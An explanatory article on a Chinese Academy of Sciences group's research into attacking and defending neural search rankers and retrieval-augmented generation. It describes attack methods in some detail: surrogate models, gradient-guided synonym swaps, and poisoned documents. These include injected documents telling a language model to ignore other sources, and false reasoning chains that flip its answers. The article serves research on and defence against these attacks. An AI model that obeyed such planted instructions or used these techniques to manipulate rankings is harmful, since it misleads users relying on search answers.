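# Research on the robustness of neural search and retrieval at the Institute of Computing Technology, Chinese Academy of Sciences

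## The research group, the systems it studies and how it measures robustness

Neural search uses neural networks to find documents and rank them by relevance. The best of these networks rank documents more accurately than earlier word-counting formulas. But small changes in wording that a human reader would hardly notice can strongly affect their rankings, and the person who writes a web page may benefit from this. Since 2021, a group at the Institute of Computing Technology (ICT) in Beijing, part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, has studied how people can manipulate neural search and how its operators can protect it.

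The group works in the academy's Key Laboratory of Network Data Science and Technology, which Jiafeng Guo directs. According to the website of the TIME Group, a team in the same laboratory, the Key Laboratory belongs to the State Key Laboratory of AI Safety at ICT. Guo's senior co-authors there are Xueqi Cheng, Yixing Fan and Ruqing Zhang, an associate professor who received her doctorate from ICT in 2019. Zhang spent a year from November 2022 at the University of Amsterdam with Maarten de Rijke, who has co-written most of the group's robustness papers since. The doctoral researchers include Chen Wu, first author of the 2021 study described below, Yu-An Liu, first author of the group's survey of the field, and Hongru Song. Zhang lists Baidu, Tencent, ByteDance and Alibaba, which all have their own search products, among her funders. Members of the group taught tutorials on robust retrieval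 at SIGIR 2024 and WSDM 2025. They also organised a SIGIR 2025 workshop with researchers from the Technion in Israel, which Liu, Nachimovsky and colleagues (2025) outlined in *Robust-IR @ SIGIR 2025*.

### One query through a search system

The group often uses the MS MARCO document collection, a Microsoft test set of 3.2 million web pages. Comparing a query such as "how long does a cracked rib take to heal" closely with every page would take too long, so the search system works in stages.

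First-stage retrieval cuts the 3.2 million pages to a short list, typically of about 100. Traditional systems use a formula such as BM25, which scores a page by how often it contains the query's words, adjusted for the page's length and how common each word is. The neural alternative is a dense retriever, a model that turns queries and pages into vectors and fetches the pages whose vectors are nearest the query's. A page on "recovery from rib fractures" can therefore reach the list even if it never uses the word "cracked". A page's vector does not depend on the query, so the system can compute all 3.2 million in advance.

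A neural ranking model then re-orders the 100 candidates. It takes the query and one candidate together as a single input, which lets it relate each word of one to each word of the other, and produces a relevance score. The system scores every candidate this way and sorts them. This takes far more computation per page than comparing vectors.

Ordinary search shows the user the list, while retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) passes the top few documents to a language model, which writes an answer from them. If a page with false claims about ribs reaches the top of the list, those claims can end up in the answer, and the user may never look at the page.

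An attacker has to get through these stages in order, because a page that first-stage retrieval leaves out never reaches the ranking model. Attackers of dense retrievers try to get an excluded page into the candidate list, while attackers of ranking models start with a page already on the list and try to move it up. *Robust Neural Information Retrieval*, a survey by the group's Liu, Zhang and colleagues published in *ACM Transactions on Information Systems* in November 2025, lists attacks on the whole pipeline as an open problem, because most researchers have attacked the two stages separately. Researchers who report a high success rate against a ranking model alone are therefore assuming that first-stage retrieval still returns the altered page.

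### Why page authors manipulate rankings

Readers give most of their attention and clicks to the first few results, so a publisher whose pages rank higher gains exposure and usually money. Search engine optimisation grew out of this incentive. Some of it improves pages within the search engines' rules, and the rest, called black-hat optimisation, exploits weaknesses in the ranking. Fairly simple word statistics can detect the oldest black-hat technique, stuffing a page with keywords, but changes aimed at a neural model can be much harder to spot.

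*Are Neural Ranking Models Robust?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) used documents from a classroom contest as test material. The contest gives some idea of what people do when a high rank is rewarded. Students on an information retrieval course wrote pages for 31 queries over eight rounds and earned bonus marks for ranking high. From the second round on, they could see every competitor's previous page and its position, but they did not know the ranking function. Assessors judged 1,113 of the 1,279 resulting documents relevant. A manipulated page can therefore still be relevant, and much of the contest was over the order of relevant pages.

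### Three kinds of robustness

Liu and colleagues divide robustness into three kinds.

- Robustness to uneven performance across queries. A model can do well on average and fail badly on some queries, even when those queries resemble its training data.
- Robustness to data unlike the training data. Users type new sorts of questions and misspell words, and document collections change.
- Robustness to attack. Someone alters documents on purpose to change the ranking.

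All three definitions start from an ordinary measure of ranking quality. A common one is the mean reciprocal rank (MRR), the average over queries of 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant document. If that document is at rank 1 for one query and rank 4 for another, the MRR over the two queries is (1 + 1/4) / 2 = 0.625. The measure is most sensitive to changes near the top of the ranking. Moving the first relevant document from rank 1 to rank 2 lowers a query's score by 0.5, while moving it from 10 to 11 lowers the score by less than 0.01. Researchers often add a cut-off, so that MRR@10 counts a query as zero if nothing relevant appears in the first ten results.

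Let R be the model's average quality on such a measure, counting only the top K results. For unfamiliar data and for attacks, the survey calls a model δ-robust if

|R(original test set) − R(changed test set)| ≤ δ

where the changed set contains either new kinds of queries and documents or the original documents plus adversarial ones. An adversarial document is one that somebody has altered so that a model ranks, retrieves or uses it wrongly, ideally without a reader noticing. In most experiments the number of added documents stays within 10% of the original number. For uneven performance, the quantity that must stay below δ is the variance of the quality score from query to query.

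The definition lets whoever runs the system choose δ, so "robust" always means robust enough for some purpose. It also covers only what happens after training, which excludes attacks on the training data. And an average like MRR can miss a successful attack. If the best page on ribs stays at rank 1 while a fraudulent clinic climbs from 50 to 2, the MRR does not change, and the model counts as perfectly robust. Detecting this case requires other measures. The group's earlier work on certified top-K robustness, a proof that no permitted alteration can lift a document into the top K, addresses it more directly.

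### The 2021 comparison

The group's first broad study, by Wu and colleagues, tested whether neural ranking models are robust. The researchers compared two traditional formulas, BM25 and query likelihood, with three learning-to-rank models, which combine hand-made features such as word counts, and six neural models. The neural models included BERT and ColBERT, which had learned general language patterns from large amounts of text before being trained to rank. The researchers measured how consistently each model performed across queries and how well it handled new types of query, new document collections, corrupted queries and the students' manipulated pages.

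Neural models were less robust than the others on three of the five tasks. Their performance fell most when the test data differed from the training data. ColBERT, trained on questions about places and tested on questions about numbers, scored 30.2% below a ColBERT trained on questions about numbers. The largest drop was in Conv-KNRM, a smaller neural model. When it was trained on a collection of government web pages and tested on MS MARCO, its MRR was 83.8% below normal. BM25 and query likelihood handled the change better, which the researchers attribute to their having few settings to tune and so little room to overfit.

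Of the eleven systems, however, BERT and ColBERT performed most consistently across queries. Part of their lead may come from how the researchers measured consistency.

 

The study measures unevenness by dividing each query's score by the model's average score, then taking the variance. If two models have the same absolute spread, the more accurate one therefore looks steadier. The study reports a correlation of −0.99 between average quality and this variance.

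The researchers corrupted the queries by changing one or two letters inside each query's words, and measured the MRR over the top 100 results on MS MARCO.

| Model | Original query | One letter edit | Two letter edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.2612 | 0.2004 | 0.1453 |
| LambdaMART (learning-to-rank) | 0.2710 | 0.2353 | 0.2100 |
| DSSM (neural) | 0.1220 | 0.1210 | 0.1209 |
| BERT (neural) | 0.2798 | 0.2026 | 0.1376 |

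Wu and colleagues rank models by the percentage of performance they lose. By this measure, DSSM is the most robust, losing under 1%, and BERT is one of the least robust, losing 50.8% after two edits. But BERT still performs better with two typos than DSSM does with none. LambdaMART would have been the best of these four models for a user who types badly.

On the students' pages, the rankings from the two traditional formulas changed least from round to round, and those from the neural models were about as stable as those from learning-to-rank. The test was mild because the students did not know which model they were writing for. A change in ranking may also be correct when the pages themselves have changed.

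The group later ran a similar test on generative retrieval, in which a model directly generates the identifier of a relevant document. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Generative Information Retrieval Models*, found poor robustness overall, though results varied by scenario. Both generative models fell below BM25 when fact-checking queries were misspelled, but they usually still outperformed it when the document collection grew.

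### What the attacker knows, and what counts as success

None of these tests involved an opponent attacking a particular model. When a test does involve one, the result depends heavily on what the opponent can see.

A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and can calculate which change to a document would raise its score most. A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs. If the outputs include relevance scores, the attack is score-based, and the attacker can test whether a change raises the score even when the document's rank stays the same. If the outputs include only rank positions, the attack is decision-based. This setting is the closest to a public search engine, which shows results in order without scores, and it is the one used in PRADA, the group's first attack on ranking models.

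Because black-box attackers cannot see inside the target model, they often train a surrogate model to imitate it. They send the target many queries, train the surrogate on the returned rankings, and then attack the surrogate with white-box methods. A document altered this way works on the target only to the extent that the two models share weaknesses.

The main metric in the ranking papers is usually the attack success rate, the share of altered documents that rank higher than their originals. It ignores how far a document rises, so a move from rank 50 to 49 counts as much as a move from 50 to 2, though only the second is likely to bring the page any readers. If ten documents start at rank 50, an attack that lifts all ten to rank 49 has a success rate of 100%, while an attack that lifts five to rank 2 and leaves the other five in place has a success rate of 50%.

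| Measure | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 100% | 50% |
| Average ranks gained | 1 | 24 |
| Share lifted into the top 10 | 0% | 50% |

The useless attack scores highest if success rate is the only measure. Liu and colleagues list the other two measures alongside it, and a success rate without at least one of them is a poor measure of harm. Papers on RAG have no shared definition of success, so their percentages are not directly comparable with those in the ranking papers.

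An attack also has to go undetected. Researchers check this with spam detectors, grammar checkers, human judges and perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. They commonly calculate perplexity with GPT-2, a model from 2019. Defenders report MRR both on untouched documents (clean performance) and with adversarial documents present, because a defence can make a system more resistant to attack but less accurate at ranking ordinary pages.

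## Experiments that attack search and retrieval-augmented generation

PRADA set the pattern for most of the group's later attacks. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *PRADA*, took documents that were already on a search system's candidate list and tried to raise each one's rank for a chosen query by swapping some of its words for synonyms. The attack is decision-based, so the attacker has only rank positions to work with. In symbols, the attacker looks for an altered document d* such that

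Rank(q, d*) < Rank(q, d) and Sim(d, d*) ≥ ε

where q is the query, d is the original document and Sim measures how close two texts are in meaning. To compute Sim, the researchers turn both texts into vectors with a separate neural network and take the cosine of the angle between them.

### How PRADA works

Wu and colleagues first built a surrogate for the target. They sent the target queries and collected the top 100 results for each. They treated the first result as relevant and the other 99 as irrelevant, then trained a BERT model to score the first above the rest, so they needed no human relevance labels.

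The next step finds the influential words. Let f be the surrogate's relevance score. For a query q and a document d, the researchers define the loss

L = Σ max(0, 1 − f(q, d) + f(q, d′))

where the sum runs over the other documents d′ on the list. A competitor adds nothing to L once d outscores it by at least 1, so a low loss means that d is near the top. The gradient of L with respect to a word's vector measures how strongly a small change to that word would affect the ranking. The attacker keeps the 50 words with the largest gradients, or 20 in a short passage.

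The attacker then shifts the vectors of those words in the direction that lowers the loss. A shifted vector rarely matches a real word, so the attacker looks up synonyms of the original word and picks the one closest to the shifted vector. After each swap, the attacker checks the document's rank in the real target, keeps the swap if the rank has improved, and otherwise restores the original word.

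That last check seems to account for most of the attack's success. When Wu and colleagues picked words at random instead of by gradient, the attack still succeeded on 86.1% of documents, against 96.7% for the full method. Shifting the vectors in random directions gave 94.7%. But when they dropped the synonym step along with its rank check, success fell to 39.6%, though it is hard to say how much each of those two changes matters. The surrogate therefore adds perhaps ten percentage points to what is largely trial and error. That trial and error would be the slowest part of the attack on the open web, because an attacker would have to publish each version of a page and wait for the search engine to crawl it again.

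### PRADA's results

The researchers attacked a BERT ranking model on two MS MARCO collections, one of full documents and one of short passages. They drew 200 queries from each and attacked nine texts per query, one from each block of ten between ranks 11 and 100.

| Measure | Documents | Passages |
|---|---|---|
| PRADA: attack success rate | 96.7% | 91.4% |
| PRADA: words changed | 4.0% | 7.8% |
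| PRADA: similarity to the original | 95.2% | 93.2% |
| Repeating the query's words: success rate | 93.1% | 99.5% |
| Random words in place of the opening: success rate | 65.9% | 9.3% |

The bottom row is a baseline for the top one. Overwriting the first 50 words of a document with random words raised its rank about two thirds of the time. Any rise counts as a success, so a high success rate on long documents is easier to achieve than it appears. Wu and colleagues do not report how many places the documents gained on average. In their one worked example, a document rose from rank 60 to rank 35.

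PRADA's main advantage over keyword stuffing is that it is harder to notice. A spam detector at its strictest setting flagged 19.2% of PRADA's documents and 99.4% of those stuffed with query words. Three human judges judged 85% of PRADA's documents to be unaltered, compared with 88% of the originals. They were less sure that the meaning had survived, rating it 1.37 on average, where 2 means fully consistent with the original and 1 means partly consistent. In the worked example, PRADA replaced "useful" with "helpful", which is harmless, but it also replaced "it" with "he".

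Judges detected PRADA's changes more often in the group's later studies, which used it as a baseline. They judged 62% of PRADA's documents to be unaltered in 2023 and 53% in 2024, compared with about 90% of the original documents in both studies. The later studies used different queries and targets, so their figures are not strictly comparable with the first estimate, but that estimate now looks too high.

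### What the later ranking attacks changed

PRADA fits a document to a single query, but a shoe seller would want to rank well for many, such as "hiking shoe" and "shoes for running". In *Topic-oriented Adversarial Attacks against Black-box Neural Ranking Models*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) built 200 groups of 20 related queries and tried to raise one document for every query in a group. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trying actions and receiving a numerical reward, here based on the surrogate's scores across the group. The better of their two versions inserts five words at the start of the document. On MS MARCO, 48.6% of documents rose for every query in their group, and the average gain was 36.7 places. The documents started near rank 100, and only 6.5% reached the top ten. When the researchers repeatedly retrained the target to treat suddenly risen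 pages as irrelevant, the share of documents that rose for every query fell to 19.8%.

The same year, the group attacked dense retrievers with multi-view contrastive learning. Contrastive learning adjusts vectors so that matching texts are close together and unrelated texts are far apart. The multi-view version represents one document by several vectors. Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026) list this attack in *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* as a black-box alternative to attacks that need the retriever's gradients.

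Liu, de Rijke and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-granular Adversarial Attacks against Black-box Neural Ranking Models*, returned to ranking models and allowed edits of different sizes: single words, phrases of two to five words, and sentences of six to ten. One learning program marks the weak spots in a document and another decides which edits to apply, up to a total of 25 words. ChatGPT scores each version for fluency and similarity to the original, and those scores enter the reward. The hardest test used the five lowest-ranked of each query's 100 candidates. These are the results on MS MARCO with BERT as the target:

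| Attack | Success rate | Average ranks gained | Reached top 10 | Reached top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA | 78.9% | 55.9 | 9.6% | 1.8% |
| Inserting query words | 89.5% | 68.2 | 23.6% | 5.9% |
| Multi-granular | 98.9% | 88.1 | 36.9% | 9.9% |

The most worrying result in this line of work is in the top-ten column. More than a third of the documents moved from the bottom of the list into the top ten, where users might click on them, and five judges took 87% of a sample of these documents to be unaltered. Nobody outside the group appears to have confirmed this result. Bigdeli, Khosrojerdi and colleagues (2026), in *Led to Mislead*, wanted to compare their own attack with this one, but found no public code and too little detail to rebuild it.

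Attack-in-the-Chain, which the group presented at the AAAI conference in 2025, replaces most of these components with a language model. As Bigdeli and colleagues describe it, the model reasons step by step and rewrites longer stretches of the document, using higher-ranked competitors as a guide. The attack needs no surrogate model because it repeatedly checks the document's rank in the target system. In *One Word is Enough*, Karmakar, Saha and colleagues (2026) report success rates of up to almost 100% for the group's two most recent ranking attacks. Bigdeli and colleagues object that a real search service may limit or charge for so many queries, and that heavy rewriting can change the message the attacker wanted to spread, such as an advertisement for a product. They are promoting a rival method, but both objections seem fair.

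### Attacks on retrieval-augmented generation

An attack on a RAG system has to get a document retrieved and then get the language model to use it. In both of the group's 2025 studies, the attacker can see the answers and the retrieved documents, and can add a document to the collection but cannot change or delete existing ones.

Song, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Silent Saboteur*, presented ReGENT, which takes a document outside the top three results and swaps words until the system retrieves it and changes its answer. The attacker again trains a surrogate, this time of the retriever, and learns from three rewards:

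- The retrieval reward is the rise in the surrogate's relevance score after each swap.
- The generation reward is a language model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how far the answer draws on the document.
- The naturalness reward is really a penalty, which applies when the text drifts too far from its starting version.

The researchers tested ReGENT on 100 factual questions from MS MARCO and 100 debate topics from Britannica's ProCon pages. An attack succeeded if it made the system give a wrong answer to a factual question or changed which side the answer took on a debate topic.

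| Language model | Factual questions | Debate topics |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 45% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44% | 41% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 43% |

With 100 questions per test, chance alone could move each figure by nearly ten points either way, so the results don't support Song and colleagues' interpretation of the differences as signs of each model's strengths. The table does show that one added document, in a collection of 8.8 million passages for the factual test, changed the answer in roughly four to five cases out of ten.

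The word "imperceptible" in the paper's subtitle applies to ReGENT's edits, not to the false information in the documents it edits. For the factual questions, the researchers had GPT-4o write documents containing the wrong answer until one ranked outside the top three. ReGENT then changed about 4% of that document's words, which got it retrieved. A fact-checker would be as likely to catch the document after the edits as before.

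On the factual questions, a much cruder attack also did nearly as well as ReGENT. Adding a single sentence that states the wrong answer succeeded 40% of the time against LLaMA-3-8B, compared with 45% for ReGENT. The system retrieved the bare sentence more often (84%, against 65% for ReGENT's documents), but the sentence changed the answer less often once retrieved (48% against 69%). On debate topics, a document that instructed the model to ignore everything else succeeded 98% of the time. Such documents are easy to spot, and human judges rated their naturalness 1.17 out of 5, compared with 4.22 for ReGENT's.

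Removing the generation reward lowered ReGENT's success rate by only five points on factual questions and three on debate topics. Weakening the surrogate retriever's training cut success by more than half in both tests. Getting retrieved was therefore harder to learn than influencing the answer, and imitating the retriever more closely helped more than tailoring the text to the language model.

In the second study, *Chain-of-Thought Poisoning Attacks against R1-based Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, are harder to mislead. They compared an ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B, with a Qwen model of the same size trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. They gave each model 100 MS MARCO questions, with the top five documents for each question.

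| Content of the added document | Ordinary model | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| One sentence with the wrong answer | 32% | 24% |
| An instruction to ignore other documents | 65% | 32% |
| A text with false supporting information | 58% | 51% |
| False reasoning towards the wrong answer | 56% | 61% |

Song and colleagues conclude that earlier attacks are much less effective against reasoning models. This is true of attacks that use instructions, whose success rate halved, but hardly true of those that use false supporting information, whose success rate fell by only seven points.

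The documents in the bottom row imitate the way the model writes out its reasoning. The researchers hypothesized that the model would mistake such a document for its own earlier thinking. The results fit this hypothesis but do not establish it, because the documents also supply extra details in favour of the wrong answer, and the experiment did not separate the effect of the form from that of the details. All the attacks became less effective as model size rose from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters.

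### Distance from real systems

None of the group's attack experiments described here used a live search engine. Wu and colleagues leave such tests to future work, and the ReGENT researchers say they did not target any commercial RAG system. A working search engine also uses evidence from outside the page, such as links from other sites, which changing the page's wording does not affect.

The experimental conditions also make it easy to train a surrogate that imitates the target model. In PRADA, both were BERT models trained with queries from the same collection. In the topic-oriented study, giving the attacker the target's actual parameters raised the success rate only from 48.6% to 49.8%, so the surrogate was nearly as useful as the target itself. The multi-granular study tested a harder case by training the surrogate on a different set of questions. The surrogate's ranking quality fell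 by about a quarter, and the attack became weaker but still worked.

All the group's studies whose results are reported above used human judges, but in small numbers. The multi-granular study had five judges and 32 documents per attack, and the study of false reasoning had three judges and ten questions. The judges assessed whether texts looked natural and whether the system's reasoning seemed sound. None of these studies measured whether users would believe the resulting answers.

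The most capable model in these tests is GPT-4o, from 2024, which later models have long since surpassed. The ranking model closest to a large language model was RankLLM, a smaller network trained to copy ChatGPT's rankings. Against RankLLM, the multi-granular attack succeeded on 95.6% of the lowest-ranked documents, slightly less than against BERT. Liu and colleagues left attacks on large language models used as rankers to future work. Bigdeli and colleagues have since tried this with their own method and report that it also works against such rankers.

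### Independent results from 2026

Karmakar and colleagues, at the Indian Statistical Institute, studied how small an edit can be and still raise a document's rank. They average the vectors of the query's words, find the vocabulary word nearest to that average, and put that word into the document. In the strongest version, the attacker has the model's parameters, tries the 20 most influential positions and keeps the best. This raised 91% of documents in a BERT model's ranking on one set of queries and 87% on another, with fewer than two words changed on average. The typical gain was 13 places on the first set and 9 on the second.

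Success rates depended heavily on the target model and on access to it. Against monoT5, a ranking model built on a different network, the same method reached 65% and 59%. Simpler versions that need no access to the model ranged from 31% to 57%. The researchers report no human judgements, so their claim that the edits are hard to notice is based only on automatic similarity scores.

Karmakar and colleagues also reran PRADA, the group's first attack, and their rerun is the closest thing to an outside check on it. PRADA succeeded on about 97% of texts against BERT, much as in the original study, but on only 60% to 70% against monoT5. In the BERT tests it changed 12% to 14% of the words, whereas Wu and colleagues had reported 7.8% for passages. To save computation, Karmakar and colleagues gave PRADA the target model's parameters, so their rerun supports the finding that BERT is fragile but does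 not show whether a surrogate model is good enough to exploit that weakness.

Li and colleagues got more reassuring results for dense retrievers when they tested corpus poisoning, in which an attacker adds documents designed to turn up for many queries. Yixing Fan of the ICT group is a co-author, so the study is not fully independent. With full access to each retriever, they generated 10 or 50 documents of optimised gibberish, added them to collections of up to millions of texts, and counted how often at least one reached the top 20 for queries the attacker had not seen. The attack succeeded for 49% to 95% of queries against Contriever, an older retriever, and for none against GTE, which is built on a large language model. Documents made for one retriever were also largely ineffective against the others.

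Success rates of 91% and 0% can both be correct, because the two experiments have little in common besides the attacker's full access to the model.

| | One-word attack | Corpus poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Target | BERT ranking model | GTE dense retriever |
| Starting point | A document among the top 100 | A new document in a large collection |
| Query | Known to the attacker | Unseen |
| Success | Rises by at least one place | Reaches the top 20 |
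| Best result | 91% | 0% |

One well-placed word can interact directly with the query in a ranking model, but not in a dense retriever, which computes the document's vector in advance. The poisoned document must also outrank millions of others for a question its writer never saw. The failure of transferred documents is not evidence against the group's black-box attacks, because most of those attacks depend on a surrogate model and Li and colleagues deliberately trained none.

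The improvement may not be due to language models in general. With BGE-M3, a retriever of the older type, poisoned documents reached the top 20 for 6.1% of MS MARCO queries when there were 50 of them. The rates were slightly higher for DIVER (8.4%) and ReasonEmbed (10.1%), which are both built on language models and trained for queries that need reasoning.

GTE's zero also comes from a single search method, which follows gradients to replace one token at a time. Full access, which Li and colleagues call the worst case, is the worst case only for that method. A better search might find documents that this one missed.

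## A mathematical guarantee for the top search results

Testing alone cannot rule out a better attack. *Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Ranking Attack for Neural Ranking Models* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) introduced CertDR, the first defence for neural ranking models that can prove, for some queries, that a whole class of attacks will fail.

It proves certified top-K robustness, which means that no permitted alteration can move a document from below rank K into the top K. The researchers protect only the top of the list, citing click-through rates of 36.4% for the first result and 2.2% for the tenth.

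The attacker may only replace words with synonyms, as PRADA does. A fixed dictionary lists the synonyms of every word, and the attacker may replace any or all of the words in a document. Nobody could check every version, because if just 20 words have three synonyms each, the document has 4²⁰ versions, or about a trillion.

### Averaging over random rewordings

CertDR avoids the search by changing the ranking model. It uses randomized smoothing, which averages a model's scores over many random variants of an input. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) had applied the technique to synonym swaps in text classification, and Wu and colleagues extended it to ranking.

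Each word w has a replacement set T_w, made up of its nearest synonyms. To score a document, CertDR replaces every word with a random member of that word's set, runs the ranking model on the result, and repeats this many times. The average is the smoothed score:

f̄(q, d) = average of f(q, R) over random variants R of d

where f is the original model's score, between 0 and 1. The smoothed scores determine the ranking that users see, and the guarantee applies to that ranking, not to the original model's.

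Averaging weakens a synonym swap because the attacker's new word has nearly the same replacement set as the old one. If a page says "fractured" instead of "cracked", most of its random variants are ones it would also have had with "cracked". The overlap o_w measures this similarity as the smallest share of w's replacement set, T_w, that also appears in the replacement set of any synonym of w. If T_w has 50 members and the least similar synonym shares 49 of them, the overlap is 0.98.

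For a whole document, the limit on what an attacker can gain is

o_d = 1 − (the product of the words' overlaps)

and the theorem is that f̄(q, d′) ≤ min(f̄(q, d) + o_d, 1) for every permitted version d′. Despite the similar symbols, a high o_w is good for the defender and a high o_d is bad.

Wu and colleagues prove this with Lagrange multipliers, but a counting argument gives the same limit. The theorem assumes that a word and its synonyms have replacement sets of equal size, so d and d′ have equally many variants. The product of the overlaps is the smallest share of variants that the two documents can have in common. Shared variants add the same amount to both averages. In the worst case, the remaining variants, a share of at most o_d, all score 0 for the original document and 1 for the altered one, so the average rises by at most o_d.

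Nobody can improve this bound knowing only the model's smoothed score, because the real model could behave like a ranker that Wu and colleagues construct. That ranker gives the original document the same smoothed score but gives a score of 1 to every variant that only the altered document can produce, so the attack raises the score by the full o_d or to the maximum of 1.

### The test for a ranked list

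A list is certified if

f̄(q, d_K) − f̄(q, d_K+1) − (the largest o_d below rank K) > 0

where d_K and d_K+1 are the documents at ranks K and K+1. The document at rank K+1 has the highest score of those outside the top K. If even that score, plus the largest gain available to any document below rank K, falls short of the score at rank K, nothing can get in. Because the model scores each document separately, this holds even if every author below rank K attacks at once.

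In an example with invented numbers, the smoothed scores at ranks K and K+1 are 0.80 and 0.55. The largest o_d comes from a document with either five or twenty replaceable words, each with an overlap of 0.98.

| | Five words | Twenty words |
|---|---|---|
| Product of overlaps | 0.904 | 0.668 |
| Largest o_d | 0.096 | 0.332 |
| Gap between the two scores | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Margin | 0.154 | −0.082 |
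| Result | Certified | Not certified |

In practice, the margin has to be somewhat larger than zero, because CertDR cannot average over every variant and instead samples 1,000 of them. It allows for an estimation error of 0.086, which gives 95% confidence in the result. The five-word list still passes, but the largest number of such words that the list can tolerate falls from 14 to 8.

A list that fails the test may still be safe. The bound assumes the worst possible model, and the real model's scores may change much less when synonyms are substituted. The test also combines the score of the document at rank K+1 with the largest o_d on the list, which may belong to a long page at rank 90 with no chance of reaching the top. Adding each document's own o_d to its own score instead could certify more lists and, apart from any extra sampling error, would never certify fewer.

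### Why long documents are hard to certify

Since o_d comes from a product, every replaceable word makes it larger. An average MS MARCO passage has 58 words. If all of them had an overlap of 0.98, o_d would be 0.69. Few neighbouring results have scores that far apart. An average document in the full collection has 1,129 words, so o_d would be practically 1 and certification would be impossible.

Some long documents pass anyway because many words have an overlap of exactly 1. In Ye and colleagues' construction, words linked by a chain of synonyms form a cluster. If the cluster has fewer than 100 members, each member's replacement set is the whole cluster, so swapping one for another changes nothing. A word without synonyms also has an overlap of 1. Whether a document passes therefore depends on how many of its words have an overlap below 1. In the example above, 14 such words make up just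 over 1% of an average document but nearly a quarter of an average passage.

### How many queries passed

Wu and colleagues tested CertDR on 200 queries from each of two MS MARCO collections, with 100 candidates per query. They applied it to BERT, to an older neural model called Duet, and to BM25. These are the percentages of queries whose lists they could certify:

| K | BERT, documents | BM25, documents | BERT, passages | BM25, passages |
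|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.5% | 3.0% | 14.0% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 10.0% | 3.5% | 7.5% | 5.5% |
| 5 | 13.0% | 3.5% | 15.0% | 4.5% |
| 10 | 3.0% | 1.5% | 9.5% | 2.5% |
| 20 | 0% | 1.5% | 3.0% | 0.5% |

Even in the best cases, about 85% of queries have no guarantee, and at K = 10 on documents, 97% have none. The share with a guarantee does not fall steadily as K increases, because it depends on the gap at a single boundary for each K. On passages, BERT's top five is certified twice as often as its top four, so a guarantee for one value of K does not carry over to a smaller one.

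Certification works far better for classifiers. Ye and colleagues used BERT to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and certified the correct label for 87.35% of them. A classifier can give a positive review a probability close to 1 of being positive, which leaves a large margin. Neighbouring search results may be almost equally relevant, in which case a good ranking model should give them similar scores, so better ranking alone may not make many more lists certifiable.

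Smoothing also makes the ranking worse. On documents, BERT's MRR@10 fell from 0.4428 to 0.3635, a loss of 18%. It fell to 0.2259 when the researchers didn't train the model on randomly reworded documents. A search service would get worse rankings on every query, including the large majority that get no certificate. It would also have to run the model on many variants of each candidate instead of once.

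### The comparison with data augmentation

Wu and colleagues also tested CertDR in practice by attacking it with PRADA. They compared it with data augmentation, a simpler defence that adds two randomly reworded copies of each document to the training data. The figures are attack success rates, so lower is better.

| Collection | No defence | Data augmentation | CertDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 96.7% | 57.0% | 40.0% |
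| Passages | 91.4% | 64.6% | 57.4% |

The last column is not comparable with the other two, because only CertDR's success rate was restricted to queries with certified lists. With K = 10 for documents and K = 5 for passages, that left 6 of 200 document queries (3.0%) and 30 of 200 passage queries (15.0%). Certified lists have an unusually large gap at rank K, so their documents may be harder to promote under any defence. A fair comparison would have reported data augmentation's results on the same queries. Without it, the experiment does not show that CertDR is the better defence.

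On lists with a proof of robustness, 40% of attacks succeed, but this does not necessarily contradict the proof. The proof only rules out entry into the top K, while any rise counts as a success, even if the document stays below rank K. Wu and colleagues do not report how many attacked documents entered the top K, which would be a direct check of the guarantee.

### What the guarantee leaves out

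The proof covers only word swaps from the defender's own synonym dictionary. It does not cover an attacker who uses a synonym missing from the dictionary, misspells a word or inserts a sentence. This excludes several of the group's own later attacks, including the one that adds five words to the start of a document. The same gap exists for text classifiers. *Text-CRS*, by Zhang, Hong and colleagues, lists word insertion alongside synonym substitution among the known attacks on them.

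CertDR also assumes that the query and the top K documents are unaltered. The guarantee does not fix the order within the top K, so a page already at rank 9 could still move to rank 1. Wu and colleagues leave this problem to future work. The certificate for a list also does not cover new pages that join the candidates later.

### RobustMask

In *RobustMask*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to remove the need for a synonym dictionary, arguing that a defender cannot know which synonyms an attacker will use. They assume instead that the attacker can replace a limited number of words with any other words. The first author, Jiawei Liu, is at Wuhan University, and his co-authors include researchers at Yale and Nanyang Technological University.

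Instead of rewording a document at random, RobustMask hides a random selection of its words and averages the scores of many such copies. BERT suits this method because it learned language by filling in hidden words. The idea comes from Zeng, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, who used it for text classifiers. If a copy hides every word that the attacker changed, it is identical to a copy of the original. Only copies that show at least one changed word can affect the result. For a text of T words with k left visible and R changed, the share of such copies is

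Δ = 1 − C(T − R, k) / C(T, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Take a 58-word passage with three changed words. If the defence hides 30% of the words, 98% of copies show a changed word, and the bound is nearly useless. If it hides 90%, only 28% do. The guarantee therefore needs heavy masking, which leaves the model about six words of the passage at a time.

Zeng and colleagues prove that the probability of the correct label can fall by at most βΔ, where β is the probability of that label among the copies that show a changed position, measured on the original text. RobustMask's theorem limits the rise in a document's score to αβΔ, but the extra factor α = 1/C(T, k) is a mistake. For example, the defence might hide one word of a two-word text at random. If the attacker changes one word, and the model gives a score of 1 whenever it sees the new word and 0 otherwise,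 the average score rises from 0 to 1/2. The correct bound allows this rise, but the one with α allows a rise of only 1/4.

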